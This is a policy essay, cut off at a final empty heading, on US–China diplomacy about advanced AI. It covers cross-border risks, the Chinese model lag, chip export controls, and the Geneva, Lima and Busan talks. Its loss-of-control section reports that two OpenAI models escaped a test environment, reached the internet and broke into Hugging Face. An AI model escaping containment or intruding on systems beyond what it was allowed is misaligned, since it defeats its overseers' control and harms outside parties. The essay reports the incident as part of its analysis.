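# US–China Diplomacy on Advanced AI, and Why It Seemed to Be Missing

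## What do the United States and China have to discuss about advanced AI?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. Many of the people who make these models call them dangerous. Dario Amodei, who now runs the American company Anthropic, warned in 2017 that an AI race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay hostile to US policy, quotes this warning and adds that Amodei has since come to firmly support winning the race.

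For most of 2025 and early 2026 the two governments held no visible talks about these dangers. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. President Donald Trump had repeatedly dismissed the fear that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to the news report *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). This raises the questions of why the governments left the subject alone for so long and why they took it up while still disagreeing about how serious it was.

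### Dangers that cross the border

Each government can deal with many of the problems people worry about in AI, such as lost jobs or biased decisions, within its own country. Three dangers are harder to contain within one country: misuse by groups that answer to neither government, loss of control over an AI system, and a military accident or misunderstanding.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for instance by launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Open-weight models make it an international problem because anyone can download their trained parameters (the "weights") and run them on private machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer can then no longer monitor who uses the model, ban anyone or take the model back, and that users can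 remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so a criminal with the same model could have attacked them before the fixes arrived.

That was research, and the models still have limits. When AISI set the earlier GLM-5.2 to attack a simulated company network, it stalled about a third of the way through the 32 steps, though a long run of this kind cost only about $46. Biology is a worry too. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models it was compared with. American companies also release open-weight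 models, so each country has reason to care what the other's developers put online.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In July 2026 the American company OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby recounts the incident in the podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* and notes that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out what had happened. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen the target, and it could just as well have been a company or ministry in China.

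A military accident or misreading could start when a weapon or warning system errs, or when one government mistakes an accident for an attack by the other. The Hugging Face break-in is a civilian example of the second. Mallaby's guest Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter ChinaTalk, said that the victims at first thought China was behind it and called the FBI, then learned two days later that it was an OpenAI test. Schneider is a commentator and was retelling the story quickly, but the confusion is easy to believe because an AI agent leaves much the same traces whoever launched it. Two days of confusion over a break-in at a software company did little damage, but the same mistake about a power grid or military network during a crisis over Taiwan could do a great deal.

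Each government could also misjudge the other's progress in AI. The Cairo Review essay argues that if either believed the other was close to a decisive lead, it might consider cyber or physical attacks on the data centres involved. Some strategists would base deterrence on the threat of such sabotage, an idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). All this is conjecture about how leaders would behave. But the governments do seem to see some connection between AI and military crises. In September 2026 they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications alongside the AI incident channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

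### Who matters on each side

In Washington, the White House decides whether to hold talks and what they will cover. The State Department conducts ordinary diplomacy, but the Treasury has led much of the trade negotiation with Beijing since 2025. Days before the September agreement, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two negotiating teams had discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations. The Commerce Department has an awkward double role because it writes the rules that keep advanced chips from China and, through CAISI, employs many of the government's experts on what AI models can do.

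On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry conducts talks with other governments. It ranks below the office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, through which the Communist Party coordinates foreign policy. Other bodies hold the technical knowledge and the power to regulate. The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services offered to the public, the Ministry of Science and Technology steers research, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the chip and telecommunications industries. China has no single counterpart to CAISI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it presented a network of safety organisations, as the Cairo Review essay describes.

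AI companies, usually called labs, know far more about their models than any ministry does. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier labs in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. The American labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). If Gul's count is right, any promise about what labs may do would have to bind many more firms in China than in the United States.

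### How far behind the Chinese models are

From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier came from the United States, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The most recent estimate is by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. It grows by a day every day until the next release, so the estimate depends heavily on the date of measurement. The best American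 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which puts China about three months ahead in open-weight models.

Other estimates from 2026 are mostly larger:

| Who measured | What they compared with the frontier | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
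| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | July 2026 | about 6 months at release |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | December 2026 | 93 days |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind overall, while Britain's AISI found it only five months behind on short hacking tasks. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but both institutes found GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Opus 4.6 came out four months before GLM-5.2. Developers' own claims deserve more suspicion. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, on coding, but CAISI measured it well below Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had built itself and that had not leaked into training data.

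Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which can make it look tiny. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart and so near parity. But the size of a percentage gap depends on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98% on a set of school mathematics problems, slightly above Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview. On a test of building software attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

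These figures exclude models that labs have not released, so the true American lead may be longer. Schneider roughly estimates that, after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the gap fell from 18 months to nine, rose to 12, and then fell to about six by July 2026. Still, a lag of three to eight months is short. AISI treats it as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone may be able to download a model with the abilities of today's closed ones. It adds that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

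### Chips and export controls

Chips are China's main constraint. Schneider estimates that the rest of the world has ten to 12 times as much computing power available as the Chinese AI industry can use. Chinese labs can still stay close to the frontier because, he points out, training a model takes much less computing power than serving it to many users. Foreign companies can also run Chinese open-weight models on their own chips.

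Chinese chipmakers are gaining market share at home. In the first half of 2026, the American company Nvidia had 34% of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28%, according to IDC research cited in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Chinese makers together passed half the market, but Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models, according to Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Chinese labs also use many chips that are not counted in these market shares. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that 24% of Chinese AI computing power comes from Nvidia chips that firms rent in data centres abroad, and another 22% from smuggled chips, as reported in Korean by 정 (2026), *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*.

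Export controls are the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to China. The Commerce Department issued the first sweeping set in October 2022. The reasoning was that advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing power and only a few companies can make the chips, so a government that controls the chips can slow a rival's AI. The rules also apply outside the United States, and they drew in Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment. The Cairo Review essay describes how later rounds changed the performance limits, covered more tools and put many more Chinese companies on a restricted list. In April 2025 the government also stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, then allowed them again that summer. The controls are among Beijing's main grievances.

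In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring data-centre operators abroad to get a licence before renting a Chinese firm more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Existing suppliers have until February 2027 to get one or stop. The rule could have a large effect, because the Institute for Progress had expected rented computing to supply more than two-fifths of China's growth in AI computing power in 2027. Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to computing abroad. These companies have reason to emphasise the harm, but outside observers also expect Chinese models to fall further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat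 as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Ahmed also blames a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities.

### Official talks, unofficial talks and readouts

Diplomats call talks between government representatives Track 1, and only these talks can commit a government to anything. Track 2 talks bring together scholars, scientists, company staff or retired officials who do not speak for their governments. These participants can try out ideas that an official could not voice without seeming to make an offer, and they often brief their governments afterwards. Track 2 talks can therefore prepare an agreement or maintain contact when official relations are bad.

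After an official meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout. The two versions seldom match exactly, and the differences can be informative. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements from September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November". "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for all AI, not a reference to superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies that they counted an earlier one. Outsiders depend heavily on readouts, and a government can leave out a conversation it wants to keep quiet, so the lack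 of visible talks in 2025 is weaker evidence that there were none than it may seem.

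## Which talks took place before 2026, in public and in private?

Official contact between the two countries on the dangers of AI began under President Joe Biden. Between November 2023 and November 2024, the governments signed an international declaration, agreed to hold talks, met once for those talks, and affirmed one sentence about nuclear weapons. They announced nothing further on the subject until May 2026. Scholars, scientists and company staff from both countries kept meeting throughout, mostly in private.

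### Bletchley and Woodside

In early November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration (Richard Weitz, *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue*, China-US Focus, 2024). The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could do serious harm, but they accepted no specific obligations. In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) considered the declaration mostly symbolic because each country would act on the risks through its own regulations.

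Two weeks later Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which says the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the governments. The Chinese statement was vaguer. According to Huang and colleagues, it listed AI with counter-narcotics and other matters on which the governments should cooperate through existing or new channels. The state news agency announced the talks more clearly in the headline of Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), but only the American government said they would be about risk.

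Matt Sheehan, who wrote the AI part of the commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, warned that several Chinese ministries wanted to lead on AI and that China's leaders had sent mixed messages about which would represent the country abroad. The Cyberspace Administration had written most of the domestic rules and drafted the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals for international AI rules that Xi had announced that autumn. But the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Bletchley. Sheehan argued that American officials needed to know which body they would be facing, because each had different skills and worries. He also advised them to start by comparing notes on testing and regulation and leave binding agreements for later.

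### One day in Geneva

The one-day talks took place on 14 May 2024, six months after Woodside. Neither government raised expectations. The day before, the White House (2024) announced an exchange of views. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, describes a meeting of mid-level officials that nobody expected to produce tangible outcomes.

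The two delegations also wanted different things. American officials said they aimed to prevent a "miscalculation" that might lead to an unintended conflict, and they ruled out technical collaboration, according to the newsletter article *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. But the Chinese side proposed joint research projects, Weitz reports, and sought to reverse the tightening American limits on technology transfers. Those limits were one of the Biden administration's central policies towards China.

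Between them, the two readouts give the membership of both delegations by agency:

- **United States:** officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led them.
- **China:** officials from the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Office. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led them.

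The American list comes from the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), which names no Chinese official. Yang's department published the Chinese readout on its WeChat blog, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it in full. The two governments described the same day as follows:

| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
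|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subject | AI safety and how each side manages risk | AI risks, global governance and other concerns of each side |
| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development for all countries, which depends on safe, secure and trustworthy systems | Economic and social development, with technology that is beneficial, safe and fair |
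| International rules | Keep building a global consensus on safe AI | A widely accepted global framework, with the United Nations in the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions on China in the field of AI |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Each government's statement included its own complaint and left out the other's. The Americans had accused China of misusing AI, and China had protested about export controls. The Associated Press noted, in a report carried by PBS, that the American spokesperson did not explain what misuse she meant. The Chinese protest is easier to interpret because the government had been making it since October 2022. The official English summary, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), refers to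 American "restrictions and repression", which is stronger than the "restrictions and pressure" of the unofficial translation.

The difference over the United Nations was a real disagreement about who should write the rules. Weitz explains that China wanted a larger UN role partly to keep American companies and officials from dominating the subject, and partly to appeal to developing countries without leading AI firms. American officials put most of their effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. Still, the two texts overlap more than the complaints suggest. Both governments said that AI carried risks and that they had explained how they handled them. Neither gave a date for another meeting.

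### Who was in the room

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the Geneva meeting produced no significant results. But he says it was the first of its kind and that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work, though he does not list them.

Other Americans have been harsher. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He said the diplomats had not prepared it properly, so the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that the United States had sent some of its best-informed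 AI policy people for a detailed technical discussion, while China had sent people who specialised in handling Americans and knew almost nothing about AI. She thought the meeting "didn't go terribly, but it also didn't go great".

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also describe a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. They believe this is why the discussion drifted from AI risks into politics and trade.

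None of these critics claims to have been present, and the delegation lists support only part of their account. The American leaders, Chhabra and Center, both worked on technology, while Yang, who led the Chinese side, handled relations with America. But four of the six Chinese bodies deal with science, industry, planning or internet regulation, and one of them, the Cyberspace Administration, had written most of China's AI rules. These bodies could still have sent people who knew little and had orders to say little. Most likely, China put diplomats in charge and kept its technical officials in supporting roles, which is a milder criticism than Toner's.

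MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. This is harder to accept, because neither readout mentions the military and neither delegation included anyone from a defence ministry. A month after the meeting, Weitz suggested that later rounds could include defence officials.

The two governments never held a second round of talks under Biden. They did cooperate at the UN General Assembly that year, where each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so this required little of either government, but it shows that the poor meeting in May had not ended all cooperation on AI.

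### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the American readout (White House, 2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary included the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. This agreement matters because the two governments had described the outcomes of Woodside and Geneva differently. The United States Institute of Peace noted that China had never made such a statement before.

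Sullivan says it took more than a year to agree on the sentence, even though hardly anyone would argue for letting a machine start a nuclear war. One reason he gives is that Chinese officials are habitually sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risk. The other is that Russia, China's most important partner, had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing to it with the United States would show the world that China and Russia differed.

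China's conduct elsewhere fits this account. The United States had committed to human control in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China to do the same, as the RSIS commentary mentions. China was quickly expanding its nuclear forces at the time, from an estimated 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 in January 2024, compared with 3,708 in the American stockpile. It also declined to join an American-drafted declaration on responsible military AI that more than 50 governments supported. At Sullivan's press briefing in Lima (White House 2024), a reporter pointed out that China had refused that autumn to sign a document from a conference in Seoul with a similar pledge on nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese and said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and that there was one now.

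China would not accept the idea at a large international meeting two months before Lima, but accepted it from Biden in Lima. Sullivan's explanation about Russia does not fully account for this change, since China's difference with Russia became just as visible in Lima. Perhaps Xi preferred to agree to the sentence at a summit with Biden, where it would count as a gesture to the United States. Sullivan also had a personal stake in presenting the result as hard-won, and there is no Chinese account of the negotiation to compare with his.

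The presidents affirmed a need, but they signed no treaty and set up no way for either side to check what the other does. Their sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An air force could still use AI to detect incoming missiles, or to rank the options for a president who has a few minutes to choose, and a human would formally have made the decision. On other military uses, the readout records only that the leaders stressed the need to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already meant, for its own reasons, to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons, and that the diplomats negotiated only when and how to say so.

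Sullivan did not claim much more at the time. Asked how imminent the danger was, he said he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about a slower danger, that two nuclear powers with strong AI industries might be unable to agree on basically anything in the field. By that standard, the sentence was a start. But Biden had two months left in office, and Sullivan told a reporter that there was "obviously" no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward.

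### What Xi and Trump said in Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, their first meeting of Trump's second term. Some reports suggested that they had promised to work together on AI. *Xi, Trump agree to deepen economic ties, advance trade consensus* (2025), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, states that both sides agreed to expand exchanges on artificial intelligence.

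The Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), does not support this. It mentions AI once, when it reports that Xi saw "good potential" for cooperation on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, artificial intelligence and infectious diseases. A separate passage on what the two presidents agreed lists the economy, trade, energy and "other fields". Xi did not say whether he meant the dangers of AI, its uses or the trade in it.

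There is even less on the American side. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal covers details such as sorghum and hardwood logs, but it doesn't mention AI talks or AI risk. It does cover the chip industry, which AI depends on. China would end its investigations of American chip companies, and the United States would suspend for a year a rule extending its export restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. Trump told reporters that he had discussed chip sales with Xi and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying its products, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

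The presidents bargained over chips at Busan, and Xi mentioned AI as a subject on which the countries might cooperate. Neither president announced a meeting, a negotiator or a date. Xi's remark fell short of a promise, but it shows that by late 2025 China was willing to include AI among the subjects it raised for the Americans to take up.

### "Barely talking"

Toner recorded her 80,000 Hours interview before the Busan meeting, and it came out less than a week afterward. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked her whether the two countries were hardly discussing an agreement on the most powerful AI. She thought so, especially when it came to official talks, and she said the two governments were "barely talking at all".

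Her first reason was how little agreement she saw at the government level on whether anyone could build human-level AI or superintelligence, how soon, or whether it would be good or bad. Governments have to believe in a danger before their diplomats can negotiate about it. Many AI company employees and safety researchers hold firm views on these questions, but Toner regards those views as still confined to a rather closed circle.

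The rest of Toner's explanation concerns the wider relationship. A president has to fit talks on AI in with everything else between the countries, and China has often broken off contact when it was angry about something else. Toner's example is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, when Pelosi was speaker of the House. Toner argues that because the United States is usually keener to talk, China can treat attending as a concession and ask for something in return, even when both sides would benefit from the meeting. Isaac Kardon had described the same practice in the Carnegie commentary two years earlier. China withheld military contacts after August 2022, then at Woodside offered to resume them as a concession.

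American diplomats have also come to doubt that agreements with China last. Toner cites the 2015 deal in which Xi promised President Barack Obama that China would stop stealing trade secrets from American companies. She says the theft paused but resumed within months. Many officials who now work on AI worked on cybersecurity at the time and remember it well. Toner also suspects that China may want AI talks largely for the prestige of meeting the United States as an equal, in which case the talks would do little to reduce risk.

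Wiblin asked whether it was therefore mostly China's fault, and Toner answered that there was "plenty of fault on China". Her evidence comes almost entirely from the years before 2025, when an American administration was asking for talks and the Chinese were hesitating. But at Busan, after the recording, Xi raised AI as an area for cooperation, and the American account left this out. Toner's history explains why officials expected little from a new round of talks, but not why the Trump administration had not asked for one.

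The two governments had been negotiating over tariffs since the spring of 2025. They agreed a truce in May and concluded a trade deal in Busan days before the interview came out, so "barely talking at all" is also too strong as a description of relations in general. But Wiblin had asked about the dangers of AI, and on that subject her description fits everything on the public record for that year.

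### The unofficial talks

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing ran an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security for the seven years up to mid-2026. So it began around 2019, well before Woodside, and continued throughout the period when no official talks were visible. Two of the American participants, Hass and R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained on the Brookings podcast what such a dialogue is for.

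Officials rarely have time to study a subject in depth. Edelman, who has worked in government, spoke of "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies that no serving official could take on. Outsiders can do that work and look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap. Both governments can then adopt the ideas that turn out well and deny involvement in any that turn out badly. Edelman said the participants do not need to trust each other, since both countries have an interest in keeping terrorists and criminals from using AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Hass recalled rounds of talks that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden advances.

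According to Weitz, experts in unofficial talks on military AI have agreed on what terms mean, gone through case studies and acted out crises in which AI might start a conflict. He found the simulations especially valuable. They can reveal, for instance, that the two sides would read the same warning differently, without any official having to admit to anything.

Some evidence suggests that unofficial talks led to official ones. American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, the same month as the Geneva meeting. One participant told DefenseScoop (2024) that AI probably would not have been among the seven deliverables the presidents took up at Woodside without earlier unofficial dialogues. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials had to become comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders. The source was anonymous and was praising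 their own kind of work. But the timing is consistent with this account, since experts had been discussing AI and security for about four years before the presidents did.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists and deal more directly with loss of control. Leading researchers from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, first met in England in October 2023. They met again in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice they called for governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. Even at the Shanghai meeting, in the middle of the official silence, prominent Chinese scientists could still sign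 warnings about losing control of AI alongside Western colleagues. The scientists spoke for themselves, though, and neither government adopted the red lines as policy.

Some meetings were secret at the time. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese AI experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions took part on the Chinese side. The talks were unofficial, but the White House and officials in China and Britain knew about them, so the American and Chinese governments could learn what the participants had said without taking part themselves.

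Participants in unofficial talks may agree that an AI system should never copy itself without permission, but they cannot order a laboratory to test for this, tell the other side about a classified incident or change an export rule. Sullivan wants these talks to continue but sees "no substitute" for direct contact between governments, even if it starts small. A plan that professors draft for handling an AI accident will be of little use in a real one if no official has agreed to take the other side's call.

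### How far was diplomacy absent?

People who say that there was "no diplomacy" on AI may mean that nobody was talking, that governments were not talking in public, or that the talking led nowhere. These descriptions fit different months:

| Months | Known official contact on AI's dangers | Description that fits |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2024 | Bletchley, Woodside, preparations for Geneva and the meeting itself | Public diplomacy with few results |
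| June to November 2024 | Private negotiation of the nuclear sentence, then Lima | Diplomacy mostly out of sight, with one modest result |
| December 2024 to October 2025 | None, though trade talks dealt with chips | No public diplomacy and no results |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | None, after Xi's mention of AI in Busan | No public diplomacy and no results |

The next joint step after Lima came eighteen months later, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to a new dialogue on AI. The gap between meetings dedicated to AI was longer. China welcomed Trump two years to the day after the Geneva talks, and the presidents agreed only that their officials should meet.

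Unofficial contact took place in every one of these months, so "no diplomacy" is wrong if it includes such contact. It is harder to say whether there was official contact in 2025. In the Lima negotiation, the two governments worked on a single sentence for more than a year, and the public saw almost nothing of it until the end. They could have done something similar under Trump. But Sullivan described that negotiation once it was over, and the Americans who followed the subject most closely treat 2025 as a real break. Hass speaks of the two governments resuming an official dialogue in 2026, and MacCarthy and Schonander write of restarting one. Secret official talks on AI risk in 2025 are possible, but there is no good reason to assume they happened.

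## Why did Washington show little interest in talks?

Under Biden, American officials asked for talks on the dangers of AI while Chinese officials hesitated. After January 2025 the Americans stopped asking. Observers have blamed the new administration's scorn for AI safety, a belief that AI is a race with only one winner, bad memories of earlier deals with China, fear of voters, and the influence of AI companies. Several of these can influence the same official, so their effects are hard to separate. But some were just as common in Washington under Biden, so they cannot by themselves explain why the Americans stopped asking.

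### The turn against AI safety

During the handover, Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to pick up the dialogue with China. He told the Los Angeles Times for its May 2026 report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* that the team had a "far more laissez-faire" view and did not seem particularly interested.

Vice President JD Vance made the change public on 11 February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. He told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly help the companies already in the lead and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* quotes him saying that nobody would win the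 AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's pledge to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy, but the United States did not, as the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported.

Vance also warned the other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term", as quoted by the media archive Grabien. His examples were subsidised cameras and 5G equipment. He was telling countries what not to buy, so the remark is weak evidence of his views on diplomacy.

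Julian Gewirtz, who had been senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety. He said this made talks with China about it a "non-starter" because the United States itself did not want them.

Gewirtz and Sullivan both worked for Biden and have an interest in making their successors look careless, but Vance's own speech supports them on this point. Still, the administration was willing to act on a specific danger at home while rejecting AI safety as a general reason for caution. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, revived a Biden proposal to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. Sullivan praised the plan's treatment of biological risks on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

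A government can want talks without believing in the most extreme dangers. In the same interview, Sullivan said he took those dangers seriously but found scenarios such as a robot apocalypse "too imponderable" for now and preferred to work on cyberattacks and biological weapons. He had still wanted to discuss AI with China.

### A race with one winner

Many American policymakers and think tanks saw AI as a contest in which the first country to reach a certain point wins everything, as the Cairo Review essay describes. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, sets out the reasoning in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* in order to reject it:

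1. A company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Graylin defines as AI about as smart as the average person and able to replace people in office work.
2. The system starts to improve itself. Each version helps to build a better one, and progress no longer depends on the speed of human programmers.
3. Very quickly the result is superintelligence.
4. Whoever controls it can break into any bank, power grid or encrypted network. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage.
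5. A country that arrives a few months late may therefore never catch up, and anything that slows the leader is dangerous.

This would rule out talks only if officials also believed that talks would slow the United States down or give China something useful. Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought that most of them did. He told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal discussions with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race and wanted to speed up. Mehta was talking about rules for AI. The same article reported that the White House was already exploring an emergency channel with Beijing, so some officials evidently considered that a separate matter.

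Graylin argues most strongly against the fourth step. He says that even a very intelligent system would lack information nobody has collected, and that new knowledge requires experiments, which take time. He also doubts that either government would use such a system to switch off the other's power grid, since they have pointed weapons at each other for decades and know how escalation ends. The need for experiments is a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't show that a lead would be harmless. The argument about escalation depends on the loser still being able to retaliate, which people who believe in a decisive advantage think the winner could prevent.

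Officials can accept most of the race argument and still want talks. Sullivan is the clearest example. He said on the podcast that he wanted the United States to win the race to powerful AI, and he defended the export controls as a way to stay ahead. But he didn't expect the race to end with one country simply winning, and he wanted "intensive" diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, objected that neither country could trust the other while both hoped for strategic dominance. Sullivan replied that it was too early for either country to declare its aims on dominance, and that some ambiguity was manageable. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) also argues that the two countries have plenty to discuss even though neither is ready to slow down.

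The Trump administration did not consistently act as if a few months would decide everything. After allowing H20 sales again, it offered China Nvidia's more powerful H200, which Beijing declined to buy. Sullivan complained that the H20 decision did not match the Action Plan's language about denying China computing power. Some officials may have hoped that such sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, an aim that is reasonable in a long commercial rivalry but strange in a short race to superintelligence. The race argument was common in Washington and probably made talks on limiting AI unthinkable for many officials, but it had not stopped Biden from asking for talks on risk.

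### The WTO and the 2015 cyber agreement

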